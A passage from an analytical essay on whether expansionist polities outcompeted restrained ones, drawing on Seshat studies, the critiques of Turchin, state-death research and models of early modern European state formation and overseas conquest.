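The Seshat databank is the most ambitious of these lists. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) explains that Seshat's researchers chose 35 regions of about 100 by 100 kilometres, spread over ten parts of the world. They identified the polity that held each region at every century mark and recorded details such as whether it had full-time bureaucrats, a postal service or chain mail. The sample therefore includes villages and chiefdoms as well as famous empires. But it leaves out any polity that rose and fell between two century marks, so polities that failed quickly are less likely to appear.

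*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used Seshat's records of 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE to test 17 possible causes of social complexity. The researchers measured complexity by a polity's size, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government. The possible causes included farm yields, irrigation, markets, money, class divisions, human sacrifice, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and military technology. They searched all 131,072 possible combinations of the 17 causes, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables.

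The best models combined agriculture with war. Polities became larger and more complex where agriculture was productive and long established and where military technology was advanced, especially where iron and cavalry had arrived. Models that replaced war with public works, trade or record-keeping scored 23 to 63 points worse, and a gap of ten points is enough to leave the weaker model with almost no support.

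Each model predicts a polity's traits in one century from conditions in the century before, which helps separate causes from effects. The models explained about 90 percent of the variance, partly because a state that is large in one century is usually large in the next. Without the terms for a polity's own past, they explained between 58 and 71 percent.

For size, the best model is:

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × farm yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

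Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest town. It rises by about one point for each tenfold increase, so a polity of 100,000 people scores about 5 and one of a million scores about 6. Yield is in tons per hectare. The variable for iron and cavalry is 0 where neither is present and 2 where both are.

In a region that people have farmed for 4,000 years, with a yield of one ton per hectare, polities tend towards a scale of about 4.7, or some 50,000 people, without iron or cavalry, and 6.1, or more than a million people, with both. The change takes several centuries, because the arrival of iron and cavalry adds only 0.32 to the scale in the first century, enough to double a polity's size.

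### What cavalry and iron measure

Nobody has a count of wars for most of these societies, so Turchin and colleagues used military technology as a stand-in for the intensity of war. Their index covers 46 items, including kinds of weapon, armour and fortification. They reasoned that people pay for expensive armour and walls when their neighbours threaten them. The index had a correlation above 0.9 with a separate measure of war intensity.

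If large states fight more wars because they are large, we can learn little from an association between war and size about what made them grow. Cavalry helps with this problem because large states could not have caused its invention. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, and it spread from there across Eurasia. Good weapons also did not accumulate mainly in states that were already large. The 2021 study found that a polity's population, territory and government had no major effect on its military technology, and that world population, closeness to the Silk Routes and the spread of iron and horses mattered more.

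This answers the worry about reverse causation well, but horses and iron did more than intensify war. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that iron tools also raised farm output. Horses carried officials and messages as well as soldiers, and the researchers attribute the Aztec Empire's small territory, less than 30,000 square kilometres, to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. Some of the effect that the model attributes to war is therefore probably due to transport.

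The timing is more persuasive. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry did. Farming led to large states much more slowly and less reliably. The most common delay was about 2,000 years, and in 23 percent of the world regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no state of 100,000 square kilometres appeared before 1500 CE. However, horses spread between neighbouring regions along routes that also carried crops, metals and ideas, so the regions are not independent tests of cavalry's effect.

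None of the 17 variables measures an expansionist orientation. Military technology indicates how dangerous a region was, but a conqueror and its victims usually lived in the same region. Territory comes closest, and the researchers included it to test a theory that aggressive expansion forced early rulers to delegate power to distant provinces and so produced the first bureaucracies. The best models of hierarchy and government did not include territory. Even if they had, this would not have shown whether a polity's rulers had sought conquest.

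Turchin and colleagues describe a case in which rulers' military capacity changed faster than their ambition could have. Before James Cook's expedition reached Hawaii in 1778, four or more chiefdoms divided the islands, and the largest island had several times been united under one ruler and then split again. Soon after Western weapons became available, a ruler named Kamehameha used them to unite the whole archipelago. The earlier struggles suggest that chiefs had long wanted to expand. Kamehameha's rivals had similar ambitions, but guns gave him the means to defeat them.

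### The replies to Turchin's book

In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), Turchin used this research to argue that competition between societies drove the growth of states, as cultural multilevel selection predicts. The book drew on a larger sample, about 800 societies according to Laura Spinney's review in *Nature*. In 2026, the journal *Cliodynamics* published a set of replies, including two by researchers who had co-written the 2022 study.

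The economist Oded Galor makes the most direct criticism of the evidence in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (2026). He objects that the data cover only armies, officials and territory, which rulers can also obtain by force, and do not measure cooperation. He adds that societies destroyed by war are underrepresented in the historical record, so the sample favours cases in which war seemed to make societies stronger.

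His third objection is that cooperation may have caused both war and the growth of the state. Societies that already cooperated well could raise armies more easily and so may have fought more often. Measuring war a century before the state grew does not remove this problem, because a cooperative culture can persist for centuries. Galor thinks farming conditions made some societies more cooperative long before they fought large wars, and that war then strengthened these societies while breaking up others.

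Cavalry originated independently, not because the peoples of China or Persia were cooperative, which partly answers him. But a disorganised kingdom could not easily buy and feed thousands of horses, so cavalry may have mainly helped states that were already well run. Galor's point about destroyed societies is harder to answer. If war made one kingdom in five stronger and ruined the other four, a database that recorded the survivor in detail and barely recorded the others would make war look much more beneficial than it was.

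Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, is much more sympathetic to Turchin's approach and regrets that historians ignore it, but names the Inca as a prominent case that the theory does not easily explain. The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without iron weapons or cavalry, about 200 times the typical size in the worked example above. Turchin and colleagues had pointed out that the Inca, unlike the Aztecs, had llamas to carry supplies. Scheidel replies that llamas do little to account for such a large and diverse empire.

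One exception cannot overturn a statistical pattern, and the equation allows some polities to grow far beyond the typical size. The Inca are still important here because one explanation of their growth involves their orientation toward expansion. By Inca custom, a dead ruler's relatives kept his estates, so each new ruler had a reason to conquer land of his own. Some historians think this drove the empire's expansion. A database of weapons and crop yields would not include such a cause.

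The anthropologist Nikolay Kradin, a co-author of the 2022 study, compared Turchin's conclusions with a separate collection of data on chiefdoms. In *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* (2026), he concludes that the data support a variable picture in which several causes contributed to the rise of states. This fits the 2022 results better than a theory of war alone, since farming appeared in all of the best models.

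### A retraction over missing data

A dispute over an earlier Seshat study showed how much results can depend on the way researchers treat missing records. In 2019 several of the databank's founders reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another, appeared only after societies had become complex. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data in *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies* and found the opposite. Most of the relevant entries were missing, and the original researchers had treated them as evidence that the belief was absent. *Nature* published the retraction in 2021 (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*).

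Suppose a society existed for ten centuries and began to write in the sixth. Nobody knows what its people believed about the gods before then. If a researcher records a belief as "absent" for the first five centuries, it will seem to arrive with writing, which tends to arrive with large states. Doing this for dozens of societies would make beliefs about the gods seem to follow social complexity almost everywhere.

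The 2022 study handled gaps in a more standard way, filling each one several times with plausible values so that uncertainty about the missing entries carried through to the results. Even so, the evidence is better for some candidate causes than for others. Swords and walls survive in the ground much better than traces of markets or beliefs, and a cause that researchers measure badly usually looks weaker than it is. Turchin and colleagues reply that the project put similar effort into recording public services and war, but that does not make the evidence for both equally good.

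*A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) had also defended the databank's methods against a different criticism, about the division of work between research assistants and expert historians. The databank's quality matters a great deal because so many studies use it. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that 30 percent of the 127 works in their survey engaged with Seshat, and that Turchin was an author of 35 percent. Several studies that agree may therefore all contain the same mistakes from the databank.

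### Grain, taxes and a tree of languages

Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, used different data and reached a different conclusion about the origin of states. They placed 868 cultures described by anthropologists on a family tree of the world's languages. Two cultures with closely related languages may both have states because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so counting them as separate cases would exaggerate the evidence. With the tree, researchers can account for shared ancestry and estimate which of two traits tended to come first.

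Opie and Atkinson defined a state as a society with at least three levels of authority above the local community. They estimated how readily cultures gained or lost each trait with and without another trait present. The table gives some of these rates, with higher numbers for changes that happened more readily.

| Change | Other trait | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a state | Intensive farming | 0.03 | 0.06 |
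| Adopting intensive farming | A state | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Becoming a state | Grain as main crop | 0 | 0.07 |
| Becoming a state | Another main crop | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Losing a non-grain main crop | A state | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Intensive farming, with irrigation or methods that shorten the time fields lie fallow, was thus more often a result of states than a cause. Grain growing usually came before states, likely because grain is easy to tax. It ripens at a predictable time, grows in plain view and stores well, whereas farmers can leave yams in the ground until the tax collector has gone. Opie and Atkinson also found that taxation tended to precede writing, although they had tax data for only 83 societies.

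The pattern has exceptions. Grain was not the main crop in 14 of the states, most of them in tropical Africa. Among the 241 societies of the Atlantic-Congo language family, the researchers found no connection between grain and states. They also caution that their model simplifies history because it treats each trait as either present or absent and leaves out the environment.

Turchin replied in *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses* that the method cannot identify the causes of state formation. One reason for caution is that states, crops and scripts often spread between peoples whose languages are unrelated, which a family tree does not represent directly. Opie and Atkinson repeated their analysis assuming that the traits appeared late within each large language family. Most results held, but the link between grain and taxes weakened when they allowed grain alone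 to be older. Their data also describe each culture at about one point in time, so they must infer the order of events, while Seshat follows regions through the centuries.

The two studies conflict over grain, which had no significant effect in the 2022 analysis. They may disagree partly because they address different questions. Grain may have helped the first states to form, while cavalry determined how large later states could become. Opie and Atkinson did not test the effect of war, so their result is not evidence against it. Their result does suggest that an early ruler's success depended heavily on what the neighbouring farmers grew. A chief eager for conquest might have had little to gain from it if the neighbours grew yams.

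### How long states last

Success can also be measured by how long a state lasts. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the mathematician Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted an average of about 220 years. Their lifespans fitted a pattern in which an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age. At that average, an empire would have a 63 percent chance of lasting another century, whether it was ten years old or 400.

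A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), concluded that age did matter. The risk of a state ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, so a few states last for millennia. According to a summary by Resilience, the study used one list of 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE and another of 291 polities from the Seshat database. Conquests, coups and droughts may end a state, but the researchers think that states become less able to recover from them as they age. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* gives environmental damage as one possible reason.

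In a mixture of strong and weak states, the average risk would fall with age even if no state changed, because the weak ones would die first. Since the risk instead rose during the first two centuries, something must have outweighed that effect. The rules for counting states may be part of the explanation, since Seshat's practice of splitting long-lived polities would make many of them appear to end after two or three centuries.

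The other list, MOROS, has a similar problem. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which describes a later version with more than 440 states, begins with the first two dynasties of Egypt. Counting dynasties as separate states makes states seem to last about as long as ruling families. The agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence that states age than it seems, although coding choices probably don't explain all of it.

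Neither Arbesman nor Scheffer and colleagues separated expansionist states from restrained ones, so their averages cannot show which kind lasted longer. The evidence on size is only slightly better. It comes mainly from Bennett's finding that very large empires were no slower to collapse from within than smaller ones.

Comparisons of size and lifespan can also mislead, because large empires would appear to last longer even if size gave them no protection. An empire that takes 150 years to reach its greatest extent has to survive that long to get there, while a state with the same ambitions that collapses after 50 years is recorded as small and short-lived. A fair test would compare large and small states of the same age and count how many of each were still independent a century later.

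### State deaths since 1816

The modern period has better records of states that disappeared. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied these states in *State Death* (2007), which counts a state as dead when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She identified 66 deaths among roughly 200 states since 1816, 50 of them violent.

Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were in the greatest danger. Each rival fears that the other will take the land between them, so each has a reason to take it first. Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided among themselves by 1795, is the classic example. A buffer state's location endangers it whether or not it is restrained. Restrained states could therefore have died more often because many of them were small countries between large ones, rather than because they were restrained.

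Some of these deaths are clear victories for expansionists. In 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt after defeating Austria and its German allies. Piedmont absorbed most of the other Italian states in a few years around 1860. But several deaths in one war of unification are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Some aggressors also died as states. The Correlates of War project, whose list of states most political scientists use, removes Germany and Japan in 1945, when the Allies occupied them after their attempts at conquest had failed.

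The project's list omits many African and Asian kingdoms because, for the years before 1920, it generally counts a state only if Britain and France had diplomatic missions there. Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher later compiled a broader list, the International System(s) Dataset, which adds more than a hundred states. Many of these lost their independence to European empires in the nineteenth century. Leaving them out makes conquest look rarer than it was and excludes many cases in which a much stronger expansionist power won.

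### Why conquest of whole states became rare

States regularly disappeared by force before 1945 but have rarely done so since. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, but a US-led coalition drove its army out within seven months. Most of the other states that disappeared in this period, such as East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, either united with another state or broke up. Between 1945 and 2025, no member of the United Nations permanently lost its independence to a foreign conqueror.

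Smaller conquests continued after 1945. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to take part of another state's territory remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a government that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. After that, governments more often seized a small area, increasingly one with few people and no garrison, and hoped the other side would not fight for it.

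China took territory this way in 1995, when it occupied Mischief Reef, an uninhabited reef that the Philippines also claimed. Pakistan tried something similar in 1999, when its soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. India fought to retake the posts, and most of the intruders had to withdraw. Altman's finding suggests that states still wanted territory after the great wars of conquest ended. But a reef or a mountain ridge adds little to a state's population or wealth, so such gains are weak evidence that expansionists still outgrow their rivals.

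Fazal explains the decline mainly by a norm against conquest, which the United States supported with its power. The response to Iraq's annexation of Kuwait fits this account well, though governments may also have come to Kuwait's rescue because it had a great deal of oil. The norm protected recognised states better than other polities. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, nine days after the territory declared independence, and held it for 24 years.

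Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation, because they make it extremely dangerous to conquer a state that has them or has a close ally with them. But they do not easily explain why many weak states without such protection have survived, including new African states whose armies could not have stopped a determined neighbour. Nor did they prevent the fighting at Kargil, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence may therefore have helped discourage governments from attempting large conquests, but not small ones.

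Economic change could also have made conquest less attractive. A conqueror can seize a wheat field or a mine more easily than the skills of a city's engineers, and states can get foreign goods through trade without using an army. But trade was already extensive before 1914, when European states were still taking colonies. Germany also extracted a great deal from occupied France during the Second World War, so conquering an industrial country can be profitable. Economic change probably explains a gradual loss of interest in territory better than a sharp change at one date.

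The spread of democracy has the same timing problem as an explanation for the decline in conquest. Democracies have rarely fought one another, but conquest of whole states had already become rare in the decades after 1945, when much of the world was still under authoritarian rule. Authoritarian governments also mostly left their neighbours' independence intact. Democracy may have strengthened the other restraints, especially where voters were unwilling to pay for wars, but it is unlikely to have caused the decline alone.

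These explanations are hard to separate because the United Nations, nuclear weapons and American predominance all arrived in 1945. Whatever the cause, small states have found it much easier to survive since then. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, many of them too weak to have deterred a nineteenth-century empire. If expansionist states ever survived better than restrained ones, the size of their advantage must have depended on the rules and weapons of the time.

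Russia's attacks on Ukraine are the most serious challenge yet to the norm. In 2014 Russia seized and annexed Crimea with little fighting, much as Altman's account would predict. In February 2022 it returned to the older method, advancing on the capital and fighting along a front of hundreds of kilometres. The attempt to take Kyiv failed within weeks. In September Russia declared four more regions annexed, although its army did not fully control them. The United Nations General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but Russia did not give up any land as a result.

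Azerbaijan's capture of Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023 drew a weaker response. An Armenian government had run the territory for about three decades, but no member of the United Nations recognised it, and other states regarded the land as Azerbaijan's. More than 100,000 Armenians fled, and the self-declared republic ceased to exist. Lists of recognised states do not record its death, even though a stronger neighbour destroyed a self-governing polity.

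The norm also depends on what its strongest supporter, the United States, does. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland or the Panama Canal. If Fazal is right about the importance of American support, such threats could weaken the norm even if never carried out, because other governments would have less reason to expect punishment for their own conquests.

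## War and the survival of states in early modern Europe

Early modern Europe, from about 1500 to 1800, is one of the best-documented settings for testing whether war eliminates restrained polities. Great powers fought one another in roughly 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700. Europe had hundreds of self-governing polities around 1500 and only about thirty by 1900. Most of the others disappeared later than one would expect from the best-known explanation, which is that war destroyed them.

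### War, taxes and larger states

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his theory as "war made the state, and the state made war". The theory begins with the cost of fighting. By the fifteenth century, cannon could bring down medieval walls within hours, so rulers built thick earth-and-brick fortifications and later kept trained soldiers year-round. To pay for this they raised taxes, borrowed, and replaced local nobles with officials who answered to the crown. Rulers who did this well could field bigger armies, take their neighbours' land and tax that too, while those who failed lost territory and sometimes their whole state.

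Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, estimate that the combined annual revenue of the major powers rose from 214 tons of silver in 1500 to 4,400 tons in 1780. Austria's army grew from 9,000 soldiers in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780. Governments regularly spent 80 percent or more of their money on their armed forces.

Tilly thought that tax offices and bureaucracies were by-products of rulers' efforts to win wars, not parts of a plan to build national states. His theory therefore predicts that war selects for the capacity to raise money and men. It is much less informative about whether eager conquerors do better than reluctant ones, because Tilly assumed that nearly all rulers pursue war.

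Tilly's estimates of the number of polities vary with the definition. Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011) cites a fall from 500 in 1500 to twenty-something in 1900. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives 80 to 500 for 1490 and about 30 for 1890. A more systematic count by the political scientist Scott Abramson has 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790. If that is right, three centuries of almost constant war reduced the number by less than a fifth, and most of the decline came in the hundred years after the French Revolution.

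### Why kings outlasted city leagues

In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt asked why territorial states prevailed over city-states and over leagues of towns such as the Hanseatic League. Leagues could be formidable in war, so military weakness was not the whole reason. In 1385 the Swabian League of southern German towns raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry. Three years later it outnumbered its enemies at the battle of Döffingen but lost, partly because some forty commissioners from the member towns had to agree on each manoeuvre.

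A king had clearer authority than a league, so he could order towns to pay and fight, standardise their coins and measures, and bind his subjects to a treaty. Foreign rulers preferred to negotiate with someone who could keep a bargain, and became reluctant to recognise leagues whose members might disown an agreement. Other rulers copied the territorial state because it worked. City-states had borders and governments of their own, so they fitted into the new system better than leagues, and many lasted longer.

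Recognition also served rulers' interests. Acharya and Lee's *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (2018) models the system of borders as a cartel in which rulers keep taxes high by not competing to govern the same people. A ruler can therefore profit from leaving a neighbour's land alone, though taxpayers may not benefit.

Spruyt accepts that war mattered but thinks Tilly treated it too much like Darwinian selection, since weak states often survived through alliances and bargaining. Spruyt gives aggression a smaller role in explaining success, because a league could lose its political standing without being conquered.

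### Small states that survived

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2017) tested the war theory on every European state he could identify between 1100 and 1790. He counted a polity as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign occupation. His data therefore include abbeys, bishoprics and single towns as well as kingdoms.

The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for this growth. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to 290 in 1790, which is smaller than modern Malta. Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The spread of cannon and standing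 armies did not noticeably change this relationship.

Abramson's explanation is economic. States stayed small in the belt of towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, where merchants were rich enough to hire soldiers and resist kings. Large states formed mainly outside this belt.

Towns might also have grown because they were independent, so Abramson used temperature to separate cause from effect. He estimated how close each area's climate came to the ideal for growing wheat, which helped feed towns, and used changes in climate to predict urban growth. By his estimates, doubling the urban population of a 100-by-100-kilometre square added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. The method assumes that climate affected the number of states only through towns, which is questionable because grain is also easy to tax. However, the result held when he controlled for estimated income.

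### Large states that grew through war

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched Abramson's border data to 346 wars between states. For every five-year period from 1490 to 1790, they recorded who had gained land from whom and whether the two had just fought each other.

Territory became much more concentrated. On the index that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used to compare Europe with China, Europe's score rose from 0.09 to 0.23, where 1 means a single state holds all the territory. Large states gained land slowly in peacetime and much faster in war. States that had already won land in war tended to win more, probably because they could tax their conquests and had experienced armies. Prussia, for example, more than doubled Silesia's tax revenue after seizing the province from Austria in 1740.

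The great powers grew in different ways. Prussia grew mostly through war, as did Russia after the mid-sixteenth century. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war. The Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire by marriage but later took large territories from the Ottomans by force.

Some historical sociologists think marriage and inheritance explain the growth of states better than war does. Once families passed their land to a single heir instead of dividing it, marriages could join whole kingdoms. Cederman and colleagues reply that many such marriages reflected the military balance. For example, Anne, the ruling duchess of Brittany, married Charles VIII of France in 1491 after his army had besieged her in Rennes. Cederman and colleagues also count land that a ruler gave up under threat as a peaceful gain if no listed war took place, so their coding probably understates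 the role of force.

### How both studies can be right

Both studies can be right, even though they use largely the same map data and seem to contradict each other. For example, suppose ten states each hold a tenth of a region. One conquers four others, while two of the remaining five each split in half between heirs.

| Measure | Before | After | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 10 | 8 | 263 to 215 (1490–1790) |
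| Average size | 10% of the region | 12.5% | 33,000 to 71,000 km² (1400–1790) |
| Median size | 10% of the region | 7.5% | 15,100 to 290 km² (1100–1790) |
| Concentration | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.23 (1490–1790) |

Abramson emphasises the median, which better describes how a typical polity fared because it gives a tiny abbey as much weight as France. Cederman and colleagues emphasise concentration, which depends mostly on the largest states and so better describes the kind of state that governed most of Europe's land.

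Their periods also differ. Abramson starts in 1100, so his trend includes centuries when Europe was still fragmenting and the expensive wars in Tilly's theory had not begun. The trend also varied by region. Outside the urban belt, the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth, roughly when Tilly would expect. Inside the belt, states continued to grow more numerous and smaller.

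The disagreement about survival instead arises because Abramson counted every state death, whether it resulted from conquest or a royal marriage. When Cederman and colleagues separated war from peace, they found that small states were more likely than large ones to die in wartime, while large states were more likely to die in peacetime. So war did threaten small states, but this was hidden in the overall figures because they included other causes of death.

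### When money began to win wars

Gennaioli and Voth asked when it pays a ruler to attack. In their model the winner takes both rulers' revenue, but the war destroys part of it. A ruler gains by attacking if:

chance of winning × share of revenue that survives the war × both rulers' revenue ≥ own revenue

Suppose a rich ruler has a revenue of 60, a poor one has 40, and a war would destroy a tenth of the total, leaving 90 for the winner. If money makes no difference in battle, each has an even chance and can expect 45 from a war, so only the poor ruler gains by attacking. If money matters so much that the rich ruler wins three times in four, he can expect 67.5 and the poor ruler only 22.5, so the rich one attacks. If the rich ruler's chance is 60 percent, both expect to lose by fighting and they stay at peace. The two rulers are equally greedy in all three cases, so who starts wars can change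 even if rulers' appetite for conquest does not.

Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to test whether money became more important to winning. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, the richer side usually won, and its chances rose with the size of its revenue advantage. Differences in population had no consistent effect.

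The evidence for a change around 1650 is weaker than the contrast suggests. Their main comparison has only 38 battles before 1650, against 215 afterwards, and the rise in the estimated effect of revenue, from 0.45 to 0.62, is well within the margin of error. Battles are also an imperfect guide to wars, because sieges often decided wars. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, supports the broader point about finance with evidence from whole wars. It reports that an advantage in credible budgets, which limited what the executive could do with public money, raised a coalition's chance of victory from 50 to nearly 80 percent.

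Costlier war did not strengthen every state. Gennaioli and Voth classed 17 European states as cohesive or divided, based on their area, ethnic or linguistic diversity, and the number of states that had existed on their territory in 1300. They checked how often tax revenue per head fell relative to wages from one fifty-year period to the next. In divided states, it fell in one in eight comparisons before 1650 and one in three afterwards. In cohesive states, it never fell before 1650 and fell in one in eight comparisons afterwards. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Galor's argument that conflict strengthens societies that already cooperate well and can break up those that do not.

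### The Holy Roman Empire

Many of Abramson's small states belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred principalities, church territories and free cities under an elected emperor. Its members taxed their own subjects, made alliances and sometimes fought one another. In 1495 they agreed to ban private war permanently and set up a common court, the Imperial Chamber Court. A free city could sue a prince there or in the emperor's own court, and the emperor could call on other members to enforce a judgment.

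The system protected small members imperfectly. In 1607 Bavaria occupied the free city of Donauwörth to enforce an imperial penalty and then kept the city. The courts could not restrain the strongest members either. When Prussia invaded Saxony in 1756, the Empire's assembly voted to send an army, which Prussia routed at Rossbach the following year. Saxony regained its independence in 1763 largely because Austria, France and Russia had also fought Prussia. Even so, hundreds of polities that could not have withstood a determined neighbour survived for three centuries after 1495. The emperors had good reason to protect these small members, who were useful allies against ambitious princes.

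The protection ended when France became stronger than the emperor. France annexed the land west of the Rhine, and the princes who had lost territory there wanted compensation. In 1803, under pressure from France and Russia, the Empire gave them nearly all the church territories and most of the free cities, leaving only six of 51 free cities independent. Napoleon forced the Empire's dissolution in 1806, and the German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had just 39 members. The loss of their protector best explains why these small polities disappeared, since they had not suddenly become more restrained or worse at collecting taxes.

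### The partitions of Poland

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was larger than France in 1772, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of it by 1795. Its revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 percent of England's by 1780. Any single member of its assembly, the Sejm, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, which made tax reform almost impossible. From 1717 the Commonwealth paid for an army of about 24,000 men. In 1780 Prussia had 181,000 soldiers and Russia had 408,000.

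Poland is therefore strong evidence that size without revenue offers little safety, but only weak evidence that restraint endangers states, because by the eighteenth century the Commonwealth could hardly have conquered anyone. It had been willing to conquer when it was stronger, and its troops occupied Moscow from 1610 to 1612.

Russia and Prussia helped keep Poland weak by protecting the veto and bribing members of the Sejm to use it. In 1791 the Sejm abolished the veto and tried to build a much larger army. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790 but refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more Polish land. Unlike the emperor in Germany, Poland's protector had more to gain from dividing the country than from preserving it.

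### Aggression, revenue and protectors

Fiscal capacity was the trait that most clearly helped great powers survive war. Small states depended more on protectors, or on rivalries that kept any one neighbour from conquering them. It is harder to tell whether aggression helped states survive, because those that chose to attack were often also the strongest.

Cederman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that expansionist states outcompeted restrained ones. Large states, especially those with earlier conquests, were more likely to start wars, and the side that started a war usually gained land. But rulers tend to attack when they expect to win, so the attackers' success may reflect their strength and timing. The study measures power mainly by territory and has no revenue figures, so it cannot compare eager and reluctant states with similar revenue. Its category of "belligerent" states,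 those at war for at least a quarter of the time since 1490, doesn't isolate expansionist states either, because it includes states that others repeatedly attacked.

Aggression could temporarily make up for a small tax base. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden extracted so much from occupied Germany that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home, but it could not hold its Baltic empire against Russia in the next century. Frederick the Great of Prussia used the same method in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when levies on Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania paid for between a third and a half of his costs. He still came close to defeat. Russian troops had briefly occupied Berlin, and his main enemies were closing in when Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace with him within months. Had Elizabeth lived a little longer, historians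 might now commonly cite Prussia as a small state that ruined itself through aggression.

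## Explanations of Europe's overseas conquests

While European rulers fought one another, Europeans were also taking land on other continents. According to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Few people in 900 would have predicted this, because western Europe was then poorer and less advanced than the Muslim Middle East.

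Both figures include Europe itself (about 8 percent of the world's land) and former colonies such as the United States. The figure for 1800 is rough, because European governments claimed much more of the Americas and Siberia than they controlled. Hoffman, an economic historian, repeated the calculation and got results between 36 and 51 percent, but kept the published figure, which is lower. By any of these estimates, Europeans took another third to a half of the world's land between 1800 and 1914.

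### A tournament between rulers

Hoffman attributes Europe's conquests to a tournament between states, in which rulers repeatedly fought for a prize and improved their weapons by doing so. The prize might be territory, trade, glory or victory over enemies of the faith. Rulers enjoyed the prize while their subjects bore most of the burden, so Europe had far more war than ordinary people probably wanted.

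In the simplest version, two rulers may fight for a prize worth P. Each must first pay a fixed cost to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. He then decides how much to spend on the war, and his chance of winning equals his share of what the two spend. Every unit of spending also has a political cost, c, which is high if the nobles resist taxes and low if they cooperate. If both rulers choose the spending that serves them best, the results are:

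total spending = P / (c₁ + c₂)

ruler 1's expected gain = P × (1 − c₁/(c₁ + c₂))²

A ruler goes to war only if his expected gain covers his fixed cost. Suppose the prize is 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If both rulers have a political cost of 1, each spends 25, has an even chance of winning and can expect a gain of 25, so both fight. If one ruler's political cost rises to 3, his expected gain falls to 100 × (1/4)² = 6.25 and he stays out. His rival then takes the prize without a war, so nobody learns to make better weapons.

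A difference in size can have the same effect. Suppose both rulers have a cost of 1, but one governs a country so small that he can raise only one unit of resources. His rival will spend 9, which leaves the small country's ruler a one in ten chance of winning 100. After paying for his one unit he can expect 9, so he too stays out. Hoffman thinks this roughly describes Japan and China after the 1590s, when Japan's invasions of Korea failed against Korean and Chinese forces.

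Frequent war improves weapons only if rulers also spend heavily. If both rulers had a cost of 10, each could still expect a gain of 25 and would fight, but together they would spend only 5 instead of 50. Hoffman argues that this problem existed in eighteenth-century India, where rulers fought often but found it politically difficult to raise money. The Turkana, herders in East Africa, are an extreme case. About 14 percent of the men die in warfare before they become fathers, but the Turkana have no state to collect taxes and have not advanced military technology.

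China invented gunpowder but was usually a single empire, so it seldom faced a rival of similar size. Its most dangerous enemies were often steppe nomads, and early guns were of little use against them. Western Europe had several major powers that were fairly evenly matched, and some of them learned to raise money cheaply. After the English captured King John II of France in 1356, his son Charles V made peacetime taxes permanent. He won support for them partly by using the money to suppress bands of unemployed soldiers who were robbing the countryside. In the city of Montpellier, the tax collected per household may have risen 21-fold in about forty years.

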